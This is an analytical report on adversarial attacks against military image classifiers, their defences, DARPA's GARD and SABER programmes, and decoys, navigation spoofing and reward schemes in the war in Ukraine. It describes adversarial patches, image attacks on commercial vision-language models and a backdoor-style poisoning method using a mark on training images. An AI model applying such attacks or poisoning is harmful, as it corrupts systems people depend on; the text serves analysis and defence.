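Those researchers could edit the image file. An opponent who can only change the scene needs a pattern that still works when a camera records it from an unknown distance and angle, in unknown light. The usual approach is to optimise the pattern's average effect over many simulated views. In 2017 Tom Brown and colleagues showed that a single patch could dominate a classifier's output whatever else was in the picture. Other researchers attacked face recognition with printed patterns on spectacle frames, put printed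 patterns on road signs, and made a printed patch that hid a person from a detector. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2019), cited a case in which an altered stop sign registered as a 45 mph speed limit.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe an early outdoor test from overhead in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They placed printed patches on or around three cars and filmed them from a building about 40 metres up and from a drone at about 60 metres. The patches reduced the detector's average confidence that a car was present by between 25 and 80 percent. For the same white car, the reduction was 80 percent with a roof patch in the shade at one site, but only 25 percent with a roof patch in the sun at the other, or with strips around the car in the sun at the first.

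Whether a reduction in confidence hides the car depends on the detector's threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the car normally scores 0.9, a 25 percent reduction leaves 0.68, and the detector still reports the car. An 80 percent reduction leaves 0.18, which hides it.

When Du and colleagues inserted the patches digitally, strips around the car worked better than a patch on the roof. The result reversed outdoors, probably because the roof patch moved with the car and stayed in view.

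### Overhead tests since 2025

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital part of that work. The paper's outdoor figures match those of Du and colleagues, whom it cites, so they do not count as a second outdoor test. Its digital results are still useful because they include patches with a random pattern. Without patches, the detector scored 56.2 percent in mean average precision, which combines the hit rate and precision across many thresholds.

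| Position of the patch | Score with a random pattern | Score with an optimised pattern | Share of the fall that a random pattern also caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20.0% | 6.0% | 72% |
| Around the car | 27.3% | 7.5% | 59% |
| On two sides of the car | 39.7% | 10.9% | 37% |

Woo and Lee attribute the fall mainly to the optimised patterns. Their own figures suggest otherwise for the roof patch, since covering much of the roof with a busy random pattern caused nearly three quarters of the fall. Without the random patch for comparison, the whole effect would have seemed to come from the optimisation. The optimised pattern had a larger advantage in reducing the detector's confidence, which it cut by 73 percent, compared with 29 percent for the random one.

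Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed adversarial roof decals using only colours measured from a real printer. In simulation, they compared the decals with control decals of the same size under 13 conditions. The adversarial decals raised object detectors' failure rates by at most 2.6 percentage points over the controls. Some models that label images pixel by pixel were more vulnerable.

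Shrestha and colleagues then photographed printed decals and detected no effect, but the test was too small to rule one out. Its upper limit on the success rate was 13.3 percent, above the 12.1 percent that the simulation had predicted. They cite earlier work by Hartnett and colleagues, who also printed patches and concluded that the threat to overhead detectors may be lower than previous research had suggested.

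Distance weakens a patch because the camera averages out fine detail. At the resolution Shrestha and colleagues assumed, 5.6 centimetres per pixel, a patch two metres wide spans about 36 pixels. If the drone flies twice as high with the same lens, the patch spans about 18 pixels and covers a quarter of the image area it did before. A longer lens restores the detail, so height alone does not protect a detector.

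Bad weather weakens both the patch and the detector. When Woo and Lee added simulated rain, fog, snow and changes in brightness, the detector's score rose from 6 to 7 percent with the optimised roof patch and fell from 56 to 34 percent without any patch.

### Thermal and radar images

The strongest outdoor results come from tests with thermal cameras. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, made clothing with patches that change how a person's body heat appears. Against YOLOv9, a detector from a widely used family, the clothing succeeded 80 percent of the time indoors and 77 percent outdoors. Randomly placed patches succeeded 27 and 23 percent of the time, so optimising the layout added about 54 percentage points in both settings, a much larger gain than Shrestha and colleagues found for roof decals.

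Success also depends heavily on the detector and the scenes. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) tested infrared patches digitally on five image collections. The average success rate across detectors ranged from 53 to 78 percent, but one detector failed on 20 percent of the images in one collection, while another failed on 97 percent of the images in a different collection.

For radar, *SAIPAS* (2025) simulated corner reflectors placed to make a model misidentify a vehicle across a continuous range of viewing angles. The attack succeeded 69 percent of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. Corner reflectors have long served as decoys, but here their echoes only have to alter a real vehicle's radar image enough for the model to misclassify it.

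Researchers call many tests "physical" or "real-world" even when the objects are very small. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used model cars at 1:24 scale, and *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) projected patterns onto printed cars 18 centimetres long. These tests include a real camera and real light, but not haze, engine heat, mud or an aircraft's vibration.

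*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested people wearing patches at several distances and angles. The patches worked best from straight ahead at 1 to 1.5 metres, far closer than most surveillance cameras are to the people they film. Each combination of distance and angle had only 20 trials, so small differences between settings could be due to chance. For example, 16 successes would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 56 to 94 percent for the true success rate.

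### Vision-language models

A vision-language model gives written answers to questions about images, and an analyst might use one to sort photographs. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tested altered images on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their ordinary browser interfaces. In one example, all three described a picture of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings, and in another they described a panda as a dog. The examples show that the attack can work on commercial models, but not how often it does, because the researchers selected them for display.

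Attacks on smaller, openly available models vary widely in their success rates. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) tried to make each model report a particular wrong object. It succeeded about 2 percent of the time against Phi-3.5-Vision and more than 45 percent of the time against Granite-Vision when larger changes were permitted. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tested commercial models and reports success rates of 46 and 64 percent for two earlier methods against GPT-4o. Its own method outperformed earlier ones against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4.

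In all three cases the attacker altered the image file itself. An opponent could do that to a photograph posted online for analysts to find, but could not alter the picture from a drone's camera without breaking into the drone's data link.

### Transfer between models

An opponent seldom has a copy of the model he wants to fool, but he can design the attack on a substitute and hope it transfers. Models trained for the same task on similar images often rely on similar cues, so an input that misleads one may mislead another.

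In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues tested whether images of handwritten digits altered to fool one model would also fool another. Images designed for one small network always fooled that network, but fooled a larger network of the same type only 6.6 percent of the time. Images designed for a heavily constrained linear model fooled the larger network 47 percent of the time, though they needed more than twice as much distortion. Random noise twice as strong as that distortion caused errors in only 4.3 percent of cases. Transfer was therefore unreliable even between simple models, but still far more effective than noise.

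Results for drone images are also uneven. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed patterned clothing using one detector, Faster R-CNN, and tested it in computer-generated images on seven others. The clothing hid the person from the original detector 93 percent of the time, from two of the others 96 percent, from YOLOv9 56 percent and from the older YOLOv3 40 percent. When they designed the pattern using YOLOv8 instead, it hid the person from YOLOv9 only 14 percent of the time, although the two detectors belong to the same family. An opponent who tests a pattern only on a substitute detector could therefore badly overestimate how well it will work against the real one.

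Four older patterns did much worse when the people changed pose. Two of those designed using Faster R-CNN hid the person from that detector less than 4 percent of the time. A flat patch that works on someone facing the camera can fold, stretch or turn out of sight as they move.

### Poisoned training images

An opponent can also attack earlier, by corrupting the images used to train a model. If enough images of decoys labelled as trucks get into the training set, the model will learn to classify decoys as trucks. More subtly, the opponent can add the same small mark to many images labelled "civilian vehicle". The model may then treat the mark as evidence of a civilian vehicle, and could mistake a military truck carrying it for one. Ordinary tests would not reveal this weakness unless the test images included the mark.

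Poisoning the training data usually requires access to the owner's data, or knowledge of which public images the owner will collect. But an owner can do this without an intruder by retraining on recorded successes that include decoys. In the worked example at the start, 60 percent of the "trucks" in such a training set would be decoys.

According to DARPA's *SABER* programme page, research has confirmed that data poisoning, adversarial patches and model theft are theoretical risks, but nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings.

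### The Marines and the cardboard box

The best-known failure of a military detector involved no optimisation. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, describes it in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* repeats the main details. DARPA was developing a system to recognise people approaching a squad in complex urban surroundings. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to touch the sensor without being detected.

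All eight succeeded, according to Phil Root, the DARPA official who told Scharre the story. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Another two hid under a cardboard box, and Root remembered hearing them giggle the whole way. One held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

The Marines did not need to know the model's weights, because they had supplied its training examples and knew to move in ways those examples did not include. They also did not have to keep the change small. The limit ε makes sense when a person might also look at the picture. A human sentry would have noticed someone giggling inside a box at once, but no person was watching alongside the detector.

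The story comes from one official's memory of one day, and Scharre warned that the result did not reflect what AI could do in 2023. A detector with far more varied training data might well recognise a person somersaulting, but it might still miss someone fully covered by a box. To detect that person, the system would have to treat a moving box as suspicious, which people do from general knowledge but the DARPA detector had not been trained to do.

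### Training against the attack

Adversarial training is the most direct reply to calculated changes. At each step, engineers attack the current model and then train it to classify the altered images correctly. In effect, they solve one problem inside another:

choose θ to minimise the average, over all training images, of the largest J(θ, x + δ, y) with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Goodfellow and colleagues added images altered by their one-step attack to the digit network's training. Its error rate on altered images fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent, and its error rate on normal images also fell slightly. Training with random noise instead left the error rate on altered images near 90 percent, as the linear example would suggest. The method required an extra attack calculation for every training image and a larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240.

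The researchers recalculated the attack for the new network, so this was a limited test against an adaptive adversary. But altered images designed for the old network fooled the new one 19.6 percent of the time, slightly more than the 17.9 percent for images designed for the new network itself. An attacker with full knowledge of a network should do at least as well as one without it, so the one-step attack was not finding the worst changes. The 17.9 percent figure therefore overstates how robust the new network was.

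The protection also covers only the kind and size of change used in training. A patch on a roof or a Marine in a box changes the image by more than a small ε. Engineers can train on patches too, but then they have to guess which patches an opponent will use.

Other defences look for signs of tampering. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) found that existing defences failed against its new attack, then built a detector for that attack with an F1 score, which combines precision and the hit rate, of up to 99 percent. Such a detector is useful against an opponent who keeps using the same method, but the score does not measure how well it would work if he changed methods. Woo and Lee suggest, but did not test, checking whether a vehicle's detections change oddly from one video frame to the next.

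Success metrics can also be misleading for defences, which should be judged by whether the detector finds the vehicle. Woo and Lee cite a 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, which found that accuracy in locating a patch may not show how effective a defence is.

### More sensors and captured decoys

Mixing sensor types is the usual advice against deception, and it should also help against calculated patterns. Clothing that alters a person's heat pattern may look odd in daylight, and a printed decal may have little effect on a thermal camera. Zhu and colleagues' success rates are for thermal detection alone. A second sensor adds hardware, weight, power use and the work of aligning the images. But if the system requires both sensors to agree, hiding from one is enough to avoid detection, as with the road sensors.

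Retraining on captured decoys is simpler. Soldiers photograph the dummies they overrun, or analysts identify them after a strike, and engineers add the images to the training data with the correct label. Confirming which objects are decoys takes time and sometimes gets people killed, and the model remains vulnerable until it has been trained on enough examples. The opponent can then alter the decoys, as both sides can in Ukraine. Adding pictures of cardboard boxes would have helped the model detect the two Marines who used one, but probably not the man who used a fir tree.

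A model that learns to reject good decoys may also miss more real vehicles, as can happen with a higher threshold. Engineers can check for this only by testing the model on recent images of both.

### GARD and SABER

DARPA announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019. According to DARPA's *GARD*, defences tended to work only against particular attacks, so the programme aimed to develop defences against broad categories of attack and a theory of why models are vulnerable. It produced public tools, including Armory, a virtual testbed where researchers can run "known attacks" (DARPA 2021) against a defence and vary the scenario.

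Repeatable tests allow fair comparisons between defences, but they use a fixed set of known attacks, whereas an adaptive adversary changes its attacks in response to the defence. If engineers tune a defence to pass the tests, it may do worse against new attacks, which would be another example of Goodhart's law, with the benchmark score as the measure.

DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that GARD was winding down and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD's last year. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) stated that most attacks had been demonstrated in laboratory conditions, with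 full access to the model, and DARPA called the operational risks "largely unknown". Turek may still have been right, but nobody had tested the defences on a fielded system under attack.

SABER, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, is meant to fill that gap with a red team, a group authorised to act as the enemy. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the plan allowed four months for preparation, nine for exercises against self-driving ground vehicles and nine for exercises against drones, followed by a short closing stage. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme manager, argued that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An opponent could also manipulate the surroundings, sensors, data links or development process.

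The exercises should be a harder test than GARD's testbed, because a red team can change its method when a defence works. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) requires the team to consider several sensors: colour cameras and lidar on the ground vehicle, and colour and thermal cameras on the drone. The team will also receive different amounts of information about the system, which should show how much less effective an attack is when the attacker has to develop it on a substitute for the real system.

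Realistic testing is expensive. Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced in May that it had won a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks for SABER and take part in field tests. The company described the planned work but reported no results.

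## Decoys and false signals in the war in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

The war in Ukraine has tested sensors and decoys under the field conditions that SABER's exercises are meant to imitate. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, both armies have tried to deceive each other's sensors and the people who monitor them. There is plenty of evidence that the decoys exist and some that they have misled people, but it is much harder to establish whether they mislead machine vision.

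### Drones, radar and radio receivers

Near the front, reconnaissance drones film the ground with daylight and thermal cameras, while radio receivers pick up the other side's transmissions. Further back, radar tracks aircraft and long-range drones. Staffs combine the data from these sensors, so hiding from one is seldom enough. A vehicle under a net may still give off heat, and its crew may reveal it by using a radio.

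Édouard Maurin served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, in the country's east. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026), he argues that concealment alone no longer protects troops on the move, so they must also give the enemy a false picture. He wants armies to aim deception at the whole chain of sensors, software and commanders, though he notes that not every such chain is automated.

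Software now does some of the targeting. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026) reports that Russia's Geran-4, a jet-powered attack drone, carries cameras and can keep tracking a target after losing contact with its operator. In many other cases, a person watching a screen still decides what the object is. A trick that fools a person may not fool software, and vice versa.

### Dummy weapons beside hidden ones

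Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found a dummy Kozerog, a mobile launcher, at a Russian position and published the footage. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* explains that the Russians leave a dummy in view and hide the real weapon nearby, so that Ukrainian drone operators searching for a weapon that has just fired find the dummy first. In another case, the Russians made a damaged tank look like the one that had just fired, while the working tank stood in a better-camouflaged shelter.

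The real shot makes the dummy more convincing because the operators already know there is a weapon in the area. They may stop searching when they find something that fits. They could counter the trick by continuing to search, but that takes drone time they could use elsewhere.

A dummy that the operators recognise can also help them find the real weapon. The brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, said that real firing positions are often close to the dummies.

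The brigade's footage doesn't show how often the tactic works. The brigade could publish this case only because somebody had recognised the dummy, and soldiers who are still fooled by one don't know to report it.

Russia has imported about €110 million worth of inflatable aircraft, tanks, air-defence systems and guns, mostly from China, according to *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026). The figure comes from Import Genius, a trade-data firm, which inferred from the customs code that the goods were made of plastic sheeting. Some of these full-size dummies imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles and can also deceive radar. A thermal camera could easily expose an inflatable that only looked like a tank, but the extra signals make a dummy harder to detect even with several kinds of sensor. The spending suggests that Russian commanders expect the dummies to work,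 but it does not measure how many Ukrainian weapons they have drawn.

### The false call at Pokrovsk

Maurin's own example was a false radio call rather than a dummy. On the night of 5 January 2025, the command post did not know whether Ukrainian or Russian soldiers held a trench at Kotlyne that its men were due to occupy the next day. The Ukrainians knew the Russians were listening to their radio, so Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called the command post for help.

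Two minutes later, a thermal camera on a drone showed two figures leaving a bunker with a third, who was unarmed. They began to check the trench. Maurin concluded that the Russians had intercepted the call and sent the two soldiers holding the position to investigate, apparently with a prisoner.

The call was therefore a way of gathering information as well as a deception. Its value depended on a search being more likely if the Russians held the trench. Suppose the command post thought it equally likely that either side held it, and that Russians in the trench would come out to search 60 percent of the time. If the Russians did not hold it, men would come out and search for some other reason 3 percent of the time. Seeing a search would then raise the chance that the Russians held the trench from 50 percent to 95 percent (0.6/(0.6 + 0.03)). Seeing nobody would lower it only to 29 percent (0.4/(0.4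 + 0.97)), because cautious Russian soldiers might have stayed in the bunker.

Maurin is describing one night from memory, and the men might have come out by coincidence, but the timing makes his explanation more likely. He says his side later used the same method to pretend to hold ground while it evacuated survivors elsewhere.

Radio interception was the sensor here, and people made the decision. They were right to check a doubtful signal against a second source, but checking exposed them to the drone.

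### False satellite-navigation signals

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so even tiny timing errors can shift the calculated position. The signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a spoofer can transmit stronger imitations. The imitations have altered timing, which makes the receiver calculate a false position.

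Suppose a drone is flying to fixed coordinates, and false satellite signals place it two kilometres east of its real position. The autopilot will correct towards the west, and the drone will come down about two kilometres west of its target. Jamming instead drowns out the real ones, so the drone must estimate its position from its own motion sensors, whose errors grow as it flies.

Ukrainian forces used an electronic-warfare system called Lima against the Kinzhal, a Russian ballistic missile launched from aircraft. Welsch reports that Lima made the missiles miss their targets by a wide margin. He describes this as jamming, but either jamming or spoofing could cause a wide miss. The case is therefore good evidence that interfering with navigation can work, but not that spoofing did. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, Russia later paused Kinzhal production, partly to build more Iskander-M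 missiles. Lima may have influenced that decision, as could many other factors.

A drone that tracks its target by camera in the last part of its flight can get around the problem, because it no longer needs correct coordinates. However, it must have picked out the right object in the image, and a dummy could cause it to pick the wrong one.

### The Gerbera and Parodiya drones

Russia's main long-range attack drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design that it builds under the name Geran. Associated Press' *Operation False Target* reports, citing an anonymous source familiar with the production, that Russian planners decided in late 2022 to send decoys along with the armed drones. By November 2024 a factory at Alabuga, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, was making about 40 unarmed drones a day and 10 armed ones. An armed drone cost an estimated $50,000, while Maurin puts the price of a decoy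 below $10,000.

The two best-known decoys are the Gerbera, made of foam, and the Parodiya, made of wood. Both carry a Luneburg lens, a ball whose layers focus incoming radar waves onto a reflecting surface at the back, which returns them the way they came. Like a corner reflector, the lens gives a small object a strong echo over a wide range of angles. On radar, the decoys resemble armed Shaheds. "For us, it's just a point on the radar," Colonel Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian Air Force's spokesman, told the Associated Press.

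Better radar might reveal the smaller body of a Parodiya, but it could not show whether a full-size Shahed had explosives inside. One Ukrainian marksman told the Associated Press that he had shot down a drone stuffed with rags and foam, and that his unit learns what a drone was carrying only after it falls.

That also makes it hard to count the decoys. The Associated Press's sources said they made up more than half of the drones in late 2024. Ihnat put the share at 50 percent in February 2025 (Romanenko, 2025, *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*) and at about 40 percent that October (Ukrinform, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*). *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) lists 5,131 launches for that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones, leaving 40 percent as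 decoys. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026) estimated about 37 percent for February 2026. Most of these figures come from the Ukrainian Air Force, so they are not independent, but the fall from about half to about two fifths is consistent.

Russian commanders also vary how they use the decoys. Konyk (2026) reports in *Russia uses Parodiya decoy drones again during attack on Kyiv Oblast* that, after a pause of several months, dozens of Parodiyas circled over Kyiv Oblast on 2 May 2026 to distract the air defences. A circling decoy occupies the defenders for longer than one that flies straight past.

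Ukraine makes decoys too. Maurin names the Spectr, a long-range drone that a Ukrainian company built to exhaust Russian air defences.

### When a decoy pays for itself

Let p be the chance that the defender engages a decoy, R the cost of the response and C the cost of the decoy. In money alone, the decoy pays when

pR > C

The exchange ratio is R/C, where R is what the defender spends responding to a decoy and C is what the decoy cost. The decoy breaks even when p, the probability that the defender engages it, equals C/R. If R is smaller than C, the side using the decoy spends more than the defender does, even if the defender engages it every time.

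A Patriot interceptor missile costs more than $3 million, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. The Sting, a Ukrainian drone that hunts other drones, costs about $2,500. The P1-Sun, a rival drone, costs about $3,000 and brought down more than 3,000 Shaheds between January and late April 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026).

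Interceptor drones often miss. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine gives their success rate as over 60 percent. At exactly 60 percent, the defender needs an average of 1/0.6, or 1.67, Stings per target, so stopping one target costs about $4,170. The table uses a price of $10,000 for a decoy and counts one missile per target, as if missiles never missed. It includes a cheaper missile at $300,000, near the bottom of Maurin's price range for Western interceptors.

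| Response | Cost to stop one decoy | Exchange ratio | Chance of engagement needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $3,000,000 | 300 | 0.33% |
| Cheaper missile | $300,000 | 30 | 3.3% |
| P1-Sun drones | $5,000 | 0.5 | Cannot break even |
| Sting drones | $4,170 | 0.42 | Cannot break even |

Russia would break even against Patriots if Ukraine fired at one decoy in 300, and come out ahead at any higher rate. It would lose more than half of what it spent on every decoy against Stings. This difference depends on the decoy's price, for which $10,000 is an upper limit. If a decoy cost $3,000, Russia would still come out ahead against Stings as long as Ukraine engaged more than 72 percent of the decoys. The interceptor prices also exclude the crews, radars and vehicles they need.

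Cheap interceptors help only if the defender rarely fires expensive ones. Suppose Ukraine stops most $10,000 decoys with Stings but fires a Patriot at about one in every 510, or 0.2 percent. Its average response would then cost $10,000, the same as a decoy, and Russia would break even.

Cheap interceptors also make it less important to recognise decoys. If 60 percent of unidentified drones are armed, spending $4,170 to stop one is worthwhile whenever an armed drone would do more than about $7,000 of damage on average. With a $3 million missile, the damage would have to exceed $5 million. A defender with enough cheap interceptors can attack everything it detects without first working out which targets are decoys.

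### Scarce missiles and crowded skies

Firing a Patriot interceptor at a foam drone is a much greater loss than the missile's price, because these interceptors are scarce. Just Security reports that Ukraine used about 700 of them in four winter months, while Lockheed Martin made only about 600 of the most advanced type in the whole of the previous year. Ukraine also needs them against ballistic missiles, which a Sting cannot stop.

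Interceptor drones were far more plentiful. Air Force Times (2026) reports that front-line units received an average of more than 1,500 a day in December 2025 and January 2026. Russia launched about 181 long-range drones a night in February 2026, including decoys. At a success rate of 60 percent, Ukraine would have needed about 300 interceptors a night to stop them all. Yet *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026) reports that interceptor drones accounted for only about 30 percent of the drones that Ukraine destroyed. The number of interceptors was probably not the main limit, since crews and radars also had to be in the right places.

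When the defender can shoot down only a limited number of drones in a night, decoys can be useful even if they lose money. Suppose Russia sends 60 armed drones and Ukraine can shoot down 80, so Ukraine stops them all. If Russia adds 40 decoys that look the same, Ukraine shoots down 80 of the 100 at random, so on average 12 armed drones get through. The decoys cost Russia at most $400,000. For that money it could have bought eight more armed drones, but Ukraine would have shot down all 68.

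The exchange ratio therefore measures only one of the attacker's aims. The Associated Press found that fewer than 6 percent of Russian drones hit a discernible target between late July and early November 2024. Even so, *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that attack drones were Moscow's cheapest way to generate effects.

### Jet drones and armed decoys

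Russia responded to cheap interceptors by building faster drones. The jet-powered Geran-4 flies about three times as fast as the propeller-driven Geran-2, and much higher. Jet-powered drones made up about 15 percent of the drones used against Ukraine in June 2026 and as many as two thirds in some August attacks, according to *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages* (Rouzovan, 2026). The overall interception rate fell from 92 percent in May to 83 percent in August. The Conflict Intelligence Team (2026), a group of investigators who follow the war, attributes the decline to the smaller share of propeller drones, which interceptor drones are effective against.

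Ukraine's defences have since improved. They stopped about 55 percent of jet drones in September and 80 percent by early December, according to statements by the president and the commander-in-chief (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). In December they stopped 95 to 100 percent of propeller drones. In one week in late November, 255 jet drones got past the defences, compared with about 70 other drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). These are the Ukrainian military's figures for its own performance, but the gap between the two types is too large to result from rounding or optimism.

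Jet drones also weaken the economic result. F-16s bring down 40 percent of the jet drones that Ukraine stops, using air-to-air missiles that are in short supply. A decoy as fast as a Geran-4 could draw those missiles and restore a high exchange ratio. But it would need a jet engine, and Russia still depends partly on costly Chinese ones, so the decoy would lose much of a foam drone's price advantage.

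Russia has been arming its decoys. Ihnat warned in October 2025 that Gerberas could carry explosives. That month the Institute for the Study of War reported that Russian forces were using Gerberas with cameras and radio control to chase moving targets. *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) reports that a larger version, the Gerbera-2, has a range of 1,200 kilometres and a 25-kilogram warhead, half the usual load of a Shahed. It also has a rear-facing camera to spot interceptor drones.

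Even an unarmed decoy can be dangerous to ignore. The Associated Press describes one with a live camera that located Ukrainian air defences and sent their positions back to Russia. Like Maurin's radio call, it could be used to gather information from the response.

Recognising a Gerbera decoy is less useful to defenders now that some are armed. When all of them were unarmed, a classifier that could reliably distinguish a Gerbera from a Shahed would have let defenders hold their fire against the decoys. Now, identifying a Gerbera would only show that the drone is less likely to carry a large warhead. Russia can make it risky to ignore any Gerbera by arming only some of them.

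### Evidence about people and about classifiers

In November 2026 Russian soldiers put uniformed mannequins in fake air-defence positions beside roads in occupied territory. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reproduces pictures from a Telegram channel whose analysts thought this was "likely an attempt to counter AI-powered drones" that find and attack targets by themselves. The pictures are good evidence of the mannequins but not of their purpose. Ukrainian drones had been attacking the supply trucks on these roads and the teams protecting them, so the Russians had reason to use decoys whether a person or software chose the targets.

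A mannequin is a much cruder device than an adversarial patch. It would fool a detector only if its shape, clothing and surroundings matched what the detector had learned to classify as a soldier. It might pass for a soldier on a daylight camera, but probably not on a thermal camera unless somebody heated it. Militarnyi's report does not include a test of the effect, which would require running the drone's own detector on footage of mannequins and real soldiers and comparing how often it identified each as a soldier.

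Maurin saw people react to a false call, but he calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He discloses that he founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, which gives him a commercial interest in the proposal.

He expects that a new false signal may work at first, but that a classifier trained on confirmed examples will then recognise it. He thinks that, at worst, the decoy will still use up some of the analysts' attention or the system's processing capacity before they reject it. He calls these hypotheses too. The first is plausible, but as with any retraining on captured decoys, the benefit would last only until the other side changed the signal.

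Ihor Fedirko, who heads an association of Ukrainian defence companies, told Rouzovan in June 2026 that it was difficult to identify a jet drone's type unless somebody shot it down. He said Ukraine had begun gathering data to make it easier to tell a Geran-3 from a Geran-5. Wreckage can supply the correct labels, but data only from drones that Ukraine shot down would underrepresent the ones that are hardest to stop.

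*Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reported in October that deception was becoming a primary task for uncrewed platforms in the US Army's new concept of operations. Unlike a stationary dummy, a drone or ground robot can carry a false signal along a route at the speed of a real unit, and the enemy's response puts no crew at risk.

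## Rewarded and fabricated reports of success in the war in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Both armies in Ukraine use video as proof of success. Ukrainian units film their drone strikes and earn points they can spend on equipment. Russian units have published videos of soldiers raising flags in towns they had not captured, some of them made or altered with AI. In both armies, the people who supply the evidence gain when their superiors accept it, so its reliability depends heavily on who checks the footage and how.

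### Points for filmed strikes

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation launched the points scheme, known as Army of Drones Bonus or ePoints, in late 2024, according to Kabachynskyi's *How Ukraine Turned a Point-Based Rewards System Into an Effective Model*. A unit that hits a Russian soldier, vehicle or weapon uploads its footage to DELTA, the software the Ukrainian armed forces use to combine drone video, satellite images and reports from the front. Specialists at Brave1, a government agency for defence technology, check the footage. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), a Washington Post report, explains that each claim needs at least two supporting videos. For one strike in April 2026, the attack drone filmed a soldier until just before it reached him, and a surveillance drone then filmed his body.

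Since August 2025 units have been able to exchange their points directly for drones, ground robots and electronic-warfare equipment on an online marketplace. The first order arrived within six days, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market*. Mukhina's *What do front-line units pick most* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the marketplace offered 1,800 items and units had ordered more than $2 billion worth. About 95 percent of Ukraine's drone units use the scheme. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "points-for-kills" procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026) says these deliveries supplement normal state supplies.

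The National Guard's 1.7 million points were worth about $195 million in November 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026). That is roughly $115 a point. Mykhailo Fedorov, now the defence minister, wrote in 2025 that an infantryman was worth 12 points. At those rates, a unit that kills or badly wounds an infantryman earns about $1,400 of equipment, a little over half the price of a Sting interceptor drone.

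Kabachynskyi defends the scheme because it sends equipment to units that get results, even little-known ones. According to dev.ua, Fedorov has also argued that competition between units produced "high-quality data from the battlefield".

### Steering units by changing the values

The government keeps the full list of point values secret but has announced several changes. In August 2025 a tank was worth only 8 points and a drone pilot 25, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The next month the government doubled the reward for killing or wounding soldiers and made a prisoner worth ten times as much as a kill, according to Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*. This gives units a strong reason to accept a surrender. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence later extended the scheme to snipers and mobile air-defence teams.

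The latest change, on 4 December 2026, gave short-range air-defence units five times as many points for downing a jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5 as for a propeller-driven Shahed, according to Laichter (2026), in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*. For example, if an interceptor crew downs 60 percent of the propeller drones it attacks, it would earn more points per attempt by attacking jets as long as it downed more than 12 percent of them. This should encourage crews to attempt difficult interceptions, but a crew that can choose between targets might also let through a propeller drone it would probably have stopped.

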